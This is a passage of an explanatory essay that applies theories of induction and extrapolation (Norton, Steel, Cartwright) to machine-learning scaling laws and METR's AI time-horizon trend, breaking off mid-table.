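He concludes that the inference about bismuth is licensed by the fact that samples of a chemical element are generally alike in their physical properties. He writes "generally" because some elements, such as sulphur, exist in several forms with different melting points. No similar fact applies to wax, because "wax" names various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Norton calls the fact that licenses an inference its *material postulate*. A postulate can license an inference even if the person drawing it has never thought about the postulate. He holds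 that every induction depends on such facts, which apply only within a particular subject. He later developed the theory in a book, *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021).

The theory explains why scientists become better at predicting as they learn more, even when their rules of inference stay the same. Before modern chemistry, people found it hard to tell which properties of one sample they could expect in others. Once chemists knew which substances were elements, they could infer much more from a single sample. They could also tell that the alchemists had failed to turn lead into gold because chemical methods could never do it, whereas chemists had at first failed to make organic matter from inorganic matter only because they had not yet found the right method.

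The theory's advice about risk is its most useful part for someone judging a trend. A person who extends a pattern only because it has held so far can hardly estimate how often such extensions succeed. If she can name the fact that would justify this particular extension, she can look for evidence about that fact. Astronomers in 1845 could not name such a fact for the Titius-Bode rule.

In some cases, the facts and the evidence together leave no risk in the inference itself. Norton's example is Newton's argument about gravity. Suppose the force on a planet falls off as 1/rⁿ, where r is its distance from the Sun. Newton showed that on a nearly circular orbit the planet then turns through an angle of

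180° / √(3 − n)

between its closest point to the Sun and its farthest. If n is 2, the angle is exactly 180°, so the closest point stays in the same direction on every orbit. If n were 2.01, the angle would be about 180.9°, and the closest point would move round by 1.8° each time. For the Earth that would make 18° in ten years, and astronomers would have noticed. Since the orbits hardly turn, n must be 2.

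Norton does not claim that the risk has disappeared. Newton took it earlier, when he accepted the laws of motion and the form of the force. The risk was real, since astronomers later found that Mercury's orbit turns slightly more than Newton's theory predicts.

### The regress of facts

If every induction needs a fact to license it, that fact needs support too. Chemists learned by induction that samples of an element are alike, and that induction needed another licensing fact, and so on. Hume had found a similar regress when he asked what past experience could show about the powers of bread.

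Norton grants that there is a regress but denies that it does any demonstrable harm. He contrasts it with the regress facing someone who defends a universal rule of induction. That person has to justify the rule by its past successes, using a second rule about rules, then justify the second by a third, and so on without end. Nobody reasons this way. Scientists do, however, routinely trace the support for a fact about bismuth to other facts about chemistry and measurement, each with its own evidence. Norton leaves open where such chains lead. They might end harmlessly in plain facts of experience, or they might run in a circle.

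His reply shows that the regress is less strange than the one facing a universal rule, but it doesn't show that the chains end satisfactorily. Skeels, in *A Tale of Two Nortons*, describes a stronger answer, that the regress stops because facts, unlike beliefs, don't need justification. This may be right about what makes an inference good, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to make one. A false belief doesn't license an inference, however confidently she holds it, so she needs some reason to think her belief is true.

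Another objection is that people disagree about more than facts. *The Facts of the Matter*, a discussion of Norton's theory that Cambridge University Press put online in 2022, accepts much of the spirit of his proposal but argues that the main disputes between theories of induction are about the proper standards and aims of inference. In practice, two people may agree on every fact about an old bridge and still disagree about whether to open it because one demands much stronger evidence of safety. But the objection does not affect the advice to find out which fact a forecast depends on.

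### The extrapolator's circle

Under Norton's theory, a researcher should look for a licensing fact about the new case, but often nobody can study the new case. The philosopher Daniel Steel examined this difficulty in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). For example, toxicologists give a suspected poison to rats because they cannot ethically give it to people. To apply the result to people, they need to know that rats and humans respond to the poison in the same way, but if they already knew how humans respond, they would not need the rats. Steel called this problem the *extrapolator's circle*.

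In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott first considers a simpler policy of assuming that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Under this policy, ignorance makes extrapolation easier to justify. A researcher who knows almost nothing about two species will know of no differences between them, so she may extrapolate freely from one to the other, while a colleague who has studied both must be more careful.

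Appealing to capacities or mechanisms does not automatically solve the problem. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on animal experiments, argues that earlier accounts based on either one fail to explain how a result can carry over despite relevant differences between the species, or how researchers can judge an animal's suitability when they know little about humans.

Steel's solution, which he called *comparative process tracing*, was to compare only some of the steps. Suppose researchers have found that a substance causes cancer in rats through a chain of events A, B, C and D. In humans, they need to examine only the stages where rats and humans are most likely to differ in ways that matter. They can save further work by choosing a late stage. If any difference at B or C would also show up at D, finding D alike in both species is evidence that B and C are alike too.

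He illustrated it with aflatoxins, poisons that certain moulds produce on crops such as peanuts and maize. Aflatoxins cause liver cancer in rats but had not been found to do so in mice. People who had eaten more aflatoxin got cancer more often, but this alone did not show that aflatoxins were the cause. Toxicologists therefore wanted to know whether humans respond to aflatoxins more like rats or mice.

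The researchers first looked at how the body breaks down aflatoxin, because that often determines whether a substance causes cancer. The first phase was similar in rats, mice and humans, though faster in mice. In the second phase, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, but rats and humans did not. The researchers then looked at later steps. In rat liver, a product of aflatoxin attached itself to DNA, and the affected cells had unusually many mutations of one particular kind. Human cells in laboratory dishes showed the same kind of mutation. The researchers concluded that the rat was a better model for humans than the mouse.

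Mice and rats are much more closely related to each other than either is to humans, so reasoning from relatedness would have led someone to wrongly predict that the two rodents would react alike. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* compares four ways of extrapolating, including reasoning from relatedness, and judges a method more reliable the more directly it establishes that the mechanisms are similar.

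The example is persuasive because decades of work had already shown toxicologists that species often differ in how their bodies break down a substance. In a new field, nobody knows which stages are likely to differ, and a difference at a stage no one thought to compare would go unnoticed. Two differences can also cancel each other out at the stage someone checks and still matter elsewhere. The method still relies partly on induction, because researchers had to generalize from a few people's cells to everyone's.

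The size of an effect is harder to apply to new conditions than its existence. Rats had fewer of the DNA attachments than human cells did, which suggested that the poison might affect people at least as strongly as rats. But Trott notes that the human cells were in dishes, while the rat cells were in living animals. The dishes might explain the difference, and testing rat cells in dishes would help to settle this.

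In social systems, an intervention can also change the structure that people have studied. Steel discusses a Malaysian village where a government irrigation project let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first the landowners and the landless labourers both benefited. But farmers now had to harvest the first crop quickly to plant the second, and the landowners found it better to rent machines than to hire labourers. They also had less reason to give the feasts and harvest bonuses that had helped them secure workers. Even an accurate study of the village before the project would have described an arrangement that the project would soon end.

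### Why programmes that work in one place fail in another

In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie addressed the same problem in public policy. They criticised the common practice of adopting a programme because a good study showed it worked somewhere else. One of their examples is class size. In the 1980s Tennessee randomly assigned pupils to small or ordinary classes, and those in the small classes did better. In 1996 California began paying schools to cut classes for the youngest pupils to about 20, but evaluations found no conclusive evidence that this improved attainment.

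Tennessee's schools had enough classrooms and qualified teachers for the experiment. California cut class sizes quickly across the whole state, so schools needed thousands of extra teachers and rooms at once. Many hired teachers without full qualifications and took over rooms used for other purposes. Small classes can help pupils in both states, but only where what Cartwright and Hardie call *support factors*, such as qualified teachers and enough space, are in place.

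Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, explains with a formula why an excellent experiment can leave the support factors out of sight. In simplified form, the outcome Y for one person is

Y = a + bX + W.

Here X is 1 if the person receives the programme and 0 otherwise, a is a starting level, and W stands for other causes that simply add to the result. The programme's effect on that person is b, which depends on the person's support factors. A well-run experiment measures only the average of b over the people who took part.

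Suppose extra evening lessons raise a child's test score by 10 points if the child has a quiet place to study, and lower it by 2 points if not, because the child falls behind on homework. In a town where 80% of children have a quiet place, the average effect is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2, or a gain of 7.6 points. In a town where only 10% have one, it is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2, or a loss of 0.8 points. The lessons work the same way in both towns. Repeating the experiment with ten times as many children in the first town would measure the 7.6 more precisely, but it wouldn't help predict the effect in the second town.

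Cartwright also concludes from this that the second town should aim for the arrangement in which the programme does the most good, for instance by opening a quiet room at the school, rather than try to reproduce the first town's mixture of children.

### The nutrition programme in Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh

Support factors alone do not explain every failure. In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, a World Bank project combined extra food for young children with health measures and nutrition advice for mothers. It covered rural districts with about nine million people, and malnutrition there fell significantly. The World Bank's evaluators credited half to three quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes. The Bank then modelled a project in Bangladesh, which began in 1995, on the one in Tamil Nadu, with little effort to adapt the design. *Warranting the use of causal claims* (2012)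 calls this a blueprint approach. After six years, Save the Children assessed the Bangladesh project and found malnutrition just as common inside the project areas as outside them.

The planners knew that advice is useless without food, so they supplied both. Mothers and other carers learned some of what they were taught, since those in the project areas knew more about looking after children than those elsewhere. But many families gave the child the project's food in place of its usual meal and passed that meal to someone else. The people the project taught also often did not decide what the children ate, because in rural Bangladesh men did the shopping, and where a young mother lived with her mother-in-law, the older woman ran the household.

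Cartwright argues that the two places may well have shared a general principle that children grow better if the person who controls their food knows about nutrition, puts the child first and has extra food to give. In Tamil Nadu, "the mother" and "the food the project supplied" fitted this description, but in Bangladesh they often did not. The planners had copied the particular arrangements rather than the more general principle behind them, which was the part that could transfer.

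She and Hardie recommend two searches before copying a programme, and CfEY's *Causation in Evidence-Based Policymaking and Education* (2021) applies them to California's class sizes. A *horizontal search* looks for the other factors that must be present alongside the programme, such as qualified teachers. A *vertical search* moves between the particular and the general. In this case, it means working out how smaller classes helped pupils in Tennessee, perhaps by giving each child more of a good teacher's attention, and what would have the same effect in California.

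These explanations of the failures in Bangladesh and California came afterwards, when people knew what to explain. Beforehand, a planner would have faced a long list of differences between India and Bangladesh, most of them harmless. Cartwright and Hardie offer no rule for when to stop searching, and someone who searches too anxiously may reject programmes that would have worked. But sometimes the information needed was already available. According to Cartwright, an evaluator learned of the influence of mothers-in-law by reading anthropologists' accounts of Bangladesh. The planners could have asked who buys and serves the food before they decided whom to teach.

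### Questions to ask of any trend

Woodward allows an intervention on a quantity only if there is a clear idea of what changing it would mean, and he doubts that anyone has a clear idea of changing a raven into a kitten. Trends over time raise a similar problem, which drugs and springs do not, because nobody can make it 2030 while leaving everything else as it is. To find out whether a trend is invariant, a researcher therefore has to ask which changeable quantities the date stands in for, and whether the outcome would still respond to each of them in the same way if that quantity changed separately from the others.

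The cistern's owner cannot change anything underground, but he can look for changes that have already happened. Suppose he checks the gauge's record for the past ten days. The water rose by 2 centimetres an hour during three days of heavy rain and at the same rate during the dry days that followed. Ten dry days would have given him just as many readings but would not have shown that the rise could continue when the weather changed.

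He also finds that the water stood still for three hours one night, and a neighbour remembers a power cut during exactly those hours. This comes close to a natural experiment, because a power cut is unlikely to affect the cistern except through something electrical. A single coincidence is weak evidence, but it suggests a possible fact of Norton's kind, that an electric pump feeds the cistern. He can test this by switching off the site's power for an hour.

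If he then wants to make the same forecast for a neighbour's cistern, he should ask at which stage the two are most likely to differ and whether he can observe that stage. He can't see the neighbour's pipes, but he can check whether her water also stopped rising during the power cut. If it rose all night, something else feeds her cistern and he can't use his record to forecast it.

He must also ask what else has to stay in place, and he can identify some of these support factors without any theory. For example, there has to be room for more water. If a tape measure shows that the overflow pipe is one metre above the surface, then at the present rate the rise will end in about fifty hours, even if the pump runs for years.

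## Scaling laws in machine learning and the search for what produces them, 2017 to 2026

Researchers who train language models can learn what a trend depends on by changing one part of the system and training it again, whereas the owner of the cistern has to wait for dry weather or a power cut. Since 2017, researchers have used such experiments to measure scaling laws. The resulting formulas have guided the design of very large models, although nobody has fully explained why the formulas hold.

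*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) traces the first of these scaling laws to 2017 work by Hestness and colleagues. For tasks in vision, language and audio, error fell as a power of compute, with exponents between −0.07 and −0.35. Doubling the compute therefore reduces the error by between about 5% and 22%.

### The formula and a worked example

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its *loss* is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the actual next token, so a lower loss means better prediction.

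Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the formula that many researchers now use:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because the next word can't always be predicted from the text before it. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, however well someone trains it. B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. Researchers find the five constants E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to the losses of models they have trained.

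*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* fitted the formula to models trained on C4, a collection of web text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) assumed that the two exponents were equal and found α = β = 0.35266, with E at about 1.869, A at about 521 and B at about 1,488. For a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of data, this gives

L = 1.869 + 521/(10⁹)^0.35266 + 1,488/(2 × 10¹⁰)^0.35266 = 1.869 + 0.349 + 0.347 = 2.565.

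At a loss of 2.565, a model typically assigns the correct token a probability of e^−2.565, or about 7.7%. The ideal predictor would assign it about 15%.

Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. Someone with four times the compute could therefore make the model four times as large, use four times as much data, or double both. The formula predicts these losses, with small differences due to rounding:

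| Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1× | 0.349 | 0.347 | 2.565 |
| 4 billion | 20 billion | 4× | 0.214 | 0.347 | 2.430 |
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 4× | 0.349 | 0.213 | 2.431 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 4× | 0.273 | 0.271 | 2.414 |

Doubling both model size and data works best. If only the model grows, the data term stays at 0.347, so even an infinitely large model could not reach a loss below 2.216 with these 20 billion tokens.

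The best model size for a compute budget C grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and the best amount of data grows as C^(α/(α+β)). When α and β are equal, both grow as the square root of C, so with 100 times the compute, the best model has 10 times the parameters and uses 10 times the data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the ratio of tokens to parameters changes as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), so the ratio hardly changes when α and β are nearly equal.

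### Two rules for spending the same compute

The square-root rule replaced an earlier one from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020). In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, they trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed straight lines on logarithmic axes over more than six orders of magnitude. In their formula for model size, each doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95, and there was no term for the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. The shape of the network hardly mattered, since changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few per cent.

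Kaplan and colleagues concluded that extra compute should go mainly into larger models. They estimated that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, so a hundred times the compute called for about 29 times the parameters but only 3.5 times the data. This rule influenced the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 and several later models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

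Hoffmann and colleagues then trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best split in three ways: by taking the lowest loss reached at each level of compute, by comparing models of different sizes trained with the same compute, and by using the formula above. The exponents for model size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, all far below 0.73.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the new rule by training Chinchilla, a model that used about the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters, 70 billion, and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large test collection and scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. It also beat its largest rivals, which had up to 530 billion parameters, on most tests. The experiment checked a prediction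 about a model much larger than any used to fit the rule, although the researchers point out that they had only two comparable runs at that scale.

### What caused the disagreement

Both teams had fitted power laws to careful experiments on the same kind of network. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their results differed because of the *learning rate*, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Researchers usually lower it gradually during training, and Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for all its models.

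In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. Using two collections of web text, they recreated Kaplan's set-up as closely as they could, then corrected its features one after another. The table gives the exponent a in the rule that the best model size for a compute budget C grows as C^a. Kaplan's team had measured an exponent of 0.88, then adjusted it to 0.73 to account for batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each change to its parameters.

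| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's original | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also match the fall in learning rate to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate for each model size, without lowering the rate during training | 0.518 | 0.497 |

Kaplan's team had not counted the compute used by the network's last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into probabilities for the next token. In the recreated series, this omission understated the compute by about 10% for the largest models and about 90% for the smallest.

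The *warmup* is an opening phase of training in which the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's team used the same warmup, about 1.6 billion tokens long, for every model. For many small models, the best point to stop training was before the warmup ended or soon after. Completing it took extra data, so small models appeared to need more data than they do. This made the data requirement appear to grow more slowly with model size than it does.

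The batch size had a similar effect. Every model used batches of about half a million tokens, so the best small models received only a few hundred updates. Tuning the batch size and related settings for each model size brought the exponent to about 0.5. Correcting for the cause Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57.

These problems did not show in how well the rule fit the data. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the recreated version of Kaplan's rule scored 0.998 and 0.999 on the two collections, while the corrected rule scored 0.998 and 0.997. In Haavelmo's terms, the old rule was confluent, because it combined how language models learn with how the experimenters had set the warmup and batch size, and it stopped being good advice when those settings changed.

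These mistakes mattered most for small models, and Porian and colleagues expect their effect to shrink as models grow. But researchers fit the line to small models and then extend it to larger ones, so errors in the small-model results skew the predictions for large models.

### Curves that bend and data that changes them

Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their data, but they knew one had to come, because even an ideal predictor has some loss. They estimated where by comparing two of their fitted formulas, without identifying a mechanism. One formula gave the loss for a compute budget spent according to their rule, and the other gave the lowest loss that a given amount of data allowed. Their rule added data so slowly that the predicted loss would eventually fall below what the data allowed. They calculated that this would happen at about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, with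 an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way.

The E in Hoffmann's formula explains one kind of bend. The other terms fall as power laws, but the total loss flattens as it approaches E. Other bends are harder to anticipate. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula that joins several straight segments on logarithmic axes with smooth bends. It fits many more curves than a single power law can, including some in which performance gets worse before it improves. But, as with a logistic curve, a bend is hard to predict from measurements taken well before it. A formula that allows more bends is also harder to refute, since a surprising result may only show that it needed another segment.

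*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested Hoffmann's formula on measurements that *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) had partly reconstructed from the original experiments. The formula fit the full set of measurements well. But when the researchers fitted it only to runs that used less compute and then predicted runs that used more, its predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew.

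The choice of data can also change the curve. Sorscher and colleagues showed in 2022, in theory and in experiments, that carefully selecting training examples can make the error fall faster than a power law. A plausible reason is that randomly chosen examples increasingly repeat what a model has already learned, so each new one adds less. The familiar slope therefore depends on how the data were collected, and another method could produce a better or worse one.

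### A training series as a nomological machine

Applying Cartwright's definition of a nomological machine to the experiments of Kaplan, Hoffmann and Porian helps to sort out what a scaling law depends on. This is an interpretation, because she did not have language models in mind when she defined the term, and they do not use her terms.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the components of a learning system: the network's architecture, the data, the task, and the learning rule with its settings. For a language model, the learning rule is the *optimiser*, which adjusts the parameters. Researchers run this system repeatedly by training models of different sizes, and the scaling law is the regularity that results.

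Some conditions work like shielding. Training has to stay stable, because a learning rate that is too high can make the loss shoot up instead of falling. The model also needs enough fresh text. Hoffmann's models were trained on each piece of text less than once on average, so their measurements can't show what happens when a developer runs out and has to repeat text. Repeated text may also explain a dispute over one exponent. The Chinese company DeepSeek found a higher exponent for model size on OpenWebText2, 0.578, and attributed it to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same collection and suspect that DeepSeek's models were trained on some of it more than once.

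For training to work the same way at every model size, a researcher has to tune its settings to the size. If she uses the same warmup and batch size for every model, she trains small models badly and large models well, even though the setup appears fixed.

Porian's team found evidence that a better-tuned training setup gives a more reliable regularity. They used their tuned series to predict the loss of a model trained with about three times the compute of the largest run in that series, and the loss fell on the predicted curve. The same kind of curve extrapolated badly when fitted to the series with poorer settings. They suggest that a smooth, predictable trend is a sign of good tuning. But three times the compute is a short extrapolation, and a badly tuned series can still produce a straight line, as the recreated version of Kaplan's rule did.

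The comparison with Cartwright also shows that someone can know all of a system's parts without knowing its mechanism. Unlike the cistern's owner, who cannot see what feeds his tank, a researcher can record every parameter, training step and piece of text. She may still be unable to calculate the exponent from them, and have to train models to measure it.

### Explanations of the power law

One explanation is that the power law comes from the data. Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model learns many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, some of which are useful far more often than others. Suppose the k-th most common skill is useful with a frequency proportional to 1/k². A model that has learned the n most common skills then has a remaining error of roughly 1/n, which is about the sum of the terms for the skills it hasn't learned. Learning twice as many skills halves the error.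 If rare skills were useful more often, the error would fall more slowly but still follow a power law.

Another group of theorists studies simplified learning systems that they can solve exactly. Some of these models link the exponent to the number of dimensions along which the data vary. For example, a program might predict each new case from the most similar example it has stored, with an error that halves when the distance between the two halves. To halve its error, the program needs twice as many examples if the cases lie along a line, four times as many if they spread over a surface, and 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions. The error therefore falls as D^(−1/d), where D is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions, so high-dimensional data give a shallow slope. Other solvable models reproduce the rule that model size should grow as the square root of compute.

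Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, object that many of these solvable systems use a fixed set of features, whereas language models learn their features during training. Power laws also appear to arise in more than one way. In 2026, Barkeshli and colleagues found power-law scaling on artificial data, such as random walks on networks, that contained no explicit power law. A researcher therefore can't tell which explanation is right just from seeing a straight line on logarithmic axes.

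### A slope derived from two properties of text

In February 2026, Cagnetta and colleagues went further and predicted the exponent for real text, which describes how fast the loss falls with more data when the model is large enough and has enough compute. They presented their derivation as the first to do this for modern language models.

They started from two measurements. A word gives some information about the words that follow, and the strength of this link between two tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^−β. (This β is unrelated to the β in Hoffmann's formula.) The next token also becomes easier to predict with more preceding text, and the uncertainty that further context could still remove after n tokens falls roughly as n^−γ.

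A collection of P tokens gives only a noisy picture of these links, with random errors proportional to 1/√P. A link over distance n stands out from the noise only if n^−β is larger than about 1/√P. The greatest distance over which a model can learn to use context is therefore

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β)).

Putting this distance into the second measurement gives the remaining loss:

L − L∞ ∝ (n*)^−γ = P^(−γ/(2β)),

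where L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and context. On this account, more data helps mainly because it lets the model use words from further back.

The team tested the result on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by AI models, and on WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
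| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | 0.177 to 0.195 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | 0.132 to 0.155 |

The measured ranges come from the five smallest datasets in each series. Nobody adjusted the predicted exponents to match the learning curves. The theory also predicted that the learning curves for different context lengths would fall on a single curve after rescaling, and in most of the experiments they did.

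Measuring γ did require trained models, because long passages almost never occur twice, so the uncertainty can't be estimated by counting them. The team used the losses of models trained on the most data available. Several architectures gave similar values, which supports the claim that γ is a property of the text. For WikiText, though, the central estimate rested on only three points. On TinyStories, the measured exponent also fell to between 0.149 and 0.175 when the team included all twelve datasets.

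These experiments were far smaller than the training runs of leading commercial models. Most used networks with about 98 million parameters, and the largest GPT-2-style network had 600 million. Even with the most data, the models could use only a few tens of tokens of context, or a few sentences. Cagnetta and colleagues note that industrial models are trained on trillions of tokens and can process more than 100,000 at once, and they leave open whether the same process limits the loss at that scale. They also trained their models on the same text at least eight times, while Hoffmann's models made less than one full pass through their data. The theory does not explain how the loss depends on model size.

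### Which changes would alter the slope

A fitted exponent describes the text and models already tried, while the derivation also gives reasons to expect particular changes to matter. Replacing simple stories with Wikipedia articles should lower the exponent from 0.185 to 0.141. Halving the removable part of the loss would then take about 136 times as much data, instead of about 42 times. In principle, someone could measure γ and β for a new collection of text and estimate its exponent before training a whole series of models on it.

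Swapping one suitable deep network for another should move the curve up or down without changing its slope, and the results for the GPT-2 and LLaMA designs fit this prediction. The prediction does not extend to shallow networks, because the derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever context the data make available. If a network learns this slowly, so that its error within the available context falls only as P^−δ, with δ smaller than the predicted exponent, δ sets the slope instead. With δ at 0.1, for example, doubling the data on TinyStories would remove about 7% of the removable loss instead of 12%. The predicted slope should also break down once the useful context reaches the maximum length the network can take in, because more data can no longer extend that context.

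Researchers can discover some of these effects without a theory. Porian's team changed settings one at a time, as Woodward recommends in his account of interventions, and found which ones altered the split between model size and data. Similarly, *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted Hoffmann's formula to models that generate text by a different method, diffusion. The exponents were similar, but the best split used 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data, with a correspondingly smaller model. The experiment showed which part of the rule carried over, but only after researchers had trained the new models.

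A correct theory is most useful for predicting the effects of changes that nobody has tried yet. The proposed mechanisms can have different implications for developers. If Michaud's account is correct, a developer could change the slope by adding examples of rare skills. If the limit is instead how much of the preceding text a model can use, the effect of those examples would depend on how they change the links between distant words. Experiments that vary the number of rare-skill examples and the links between distant words separately could help decide between the accounts.

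### Whether deep learning is following the path of physics

Kaplan's team compared their scaling laws with the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules. Physicists later explained that law by the motion of molecules, and Kaplan's team had hoped from the beginning for a similar account of learning.

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that a theory of deep learning is emerging, and they proposed calling it *learning mechanics*. As evidence, they point to simplified systems that theorists can solve, mathematical limits such as infinitely wide networks, empirical laws, a better understanding of training settings, and behaviour that recurs in very different networks. They compare the empirical laws to laws in physics, including those of Kepler, Boyle and Hooke. They also argue that deep learning is unusually easy to study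 because its equations are known and researchers can measure everything in it, and that the obstacle is its complexity.

The historical comparison is encouraging but selective, because it lists only laws that earned a lasting place in physics. The Titius-Bode rule also fitted its data and made successful predictions, but no one found a comparable theory to explain it. A better reason for optimism is that researchers can test explanations of scaling laws by experiment, as Cagnetta's team did, whereas astronomers could not move the planets to test explanations of the Titius-Bode rule. Simon and colleagues still count predicting scaling laws among the field's open problems, and they say that a mature theory should include the limits of its application.

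### Why predictable loss does not give predictable abilities

Even a complete theory of the loss would leave out much of what people want to know about a model. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish two versions of the *scaling hypothesis*. In the weak version, a model's loss falls as a power law as training compute grows. In the strong version, new abilities appear unexpectedly as the loss falls.

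They consider the weak version falsifiable but uninteresting on its own. The hypothesis is wrong if the loss stops falling the way it predicts. (A formula with a floor, like Hoffmann's, needs a more careful test, because it already predicts some flattening.) They argue that nobody can falsify the strong version as it stands, because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when. If a larger model gains no new ability, a supporter can always say the next one will.

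Calling the weak version "uninteresting" is too harsh, since it helped Hoffmann's team build a better model with the same compute. But the criticism of the strong version is fair, and forecasters can answer it by making a definite claim that could turn out to be false, such as "A model with a loss of 2.0 on this text will answer 80% of these questions correctly."

Such claims are hard to get right because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a new model raises the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 90%. The new model would be fairly good at arithmetic where the old one was nearly useless, but the average loss would fall by only 0.00045, too little to notice on a curve that runs from 2.6 to 2.4.

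The way people score a test can also make steady improvement look like a jump. If an answer has ten tokens and all of them must be right, a model that gets each token right 50% of the time, independently, will answer correctly about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per token it succeeds about 11% of the time, at 90% about 35%, and at 99% about 90%. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite a 2023 study by Schaeffer and colleagues in which sudden gains in arithmetic disappeared when the researchers gave credit for partly correct answers. The jump may still matter to someone who needs the whole answer to be right, but they could have predicted it by measuring the success rate per token.

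Chinchilla's gains over Gopher were uneven. By a rough calculation with the C4 constants, which come from different text, its loss should have been only about 0.026 lower, yet its average MMLU score was 7.6 percentage points higher. It did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects and equally well in two, but worse in college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Despite its lower loss, it produced toxic text at almost the same rate as Gopher.

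Some researchers now try to predict test performance directly, as Gadre and colleagues did in 2024 for models trained on more data than the compute-optimal rule recommends. Porian and colleagues still describe predicting abilities from small models as an important open problem, because most of the abilities do not appear at the scales they studied. When small models all fail a test, their scores show no trend that a forecaster could extrapolate.

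The tests are another difficulty. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin point out that psychologists trust human intelligence tests partly because people who do well on one tend to do well on others. But nobody can assume that the same tests measure a single underlying ability in a language model. They recommend that researchers use several kinds of score and publish their predictions before training a larger model.

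## What drives the AI capability trend lines, and what happened as conditions changed, 2019 to 2026

Nobody can yet calculate a model's abilities from its loss, so forecasters extrapolate the abilities themselves, usually starting from METR's time horizons. That trend line rose steadily from 2019 to early 2025 and has since become steeper. Anyone extending it needs to know why it steepened, because the line may return to its old slope if the cause soon runs out.

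### METR's series and its doubling times

In METR's first analysis, the time horizon (the length of task that a model completes half the time) doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, using 228 tasks instead of 170. This raised GPT-5's estimated horizon from 138 minutes to 214, although the model hadn't changed. The table shows some of the January values. The last row gives METR's later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, as reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

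| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

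The last interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. To find the length at which a model's success falls to 50%, METR needs many tasks that the model usually fails. The enlarged collection had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for just five of them. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

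METR had already corrected a curve-fitting mistake on 3 March 2026. It reported in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that the correction lowered the time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. This affects individual estimates more than the trend. If a horizon doubles every 89 days for two years, lowering the last value by 20% raises the doubling time calculated from the first and last values to only about 93 days.

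The choice of tasks made a bigger difference. METR gave these doubling times in January, before the correction:

| Models released | With 170 tasks | With 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
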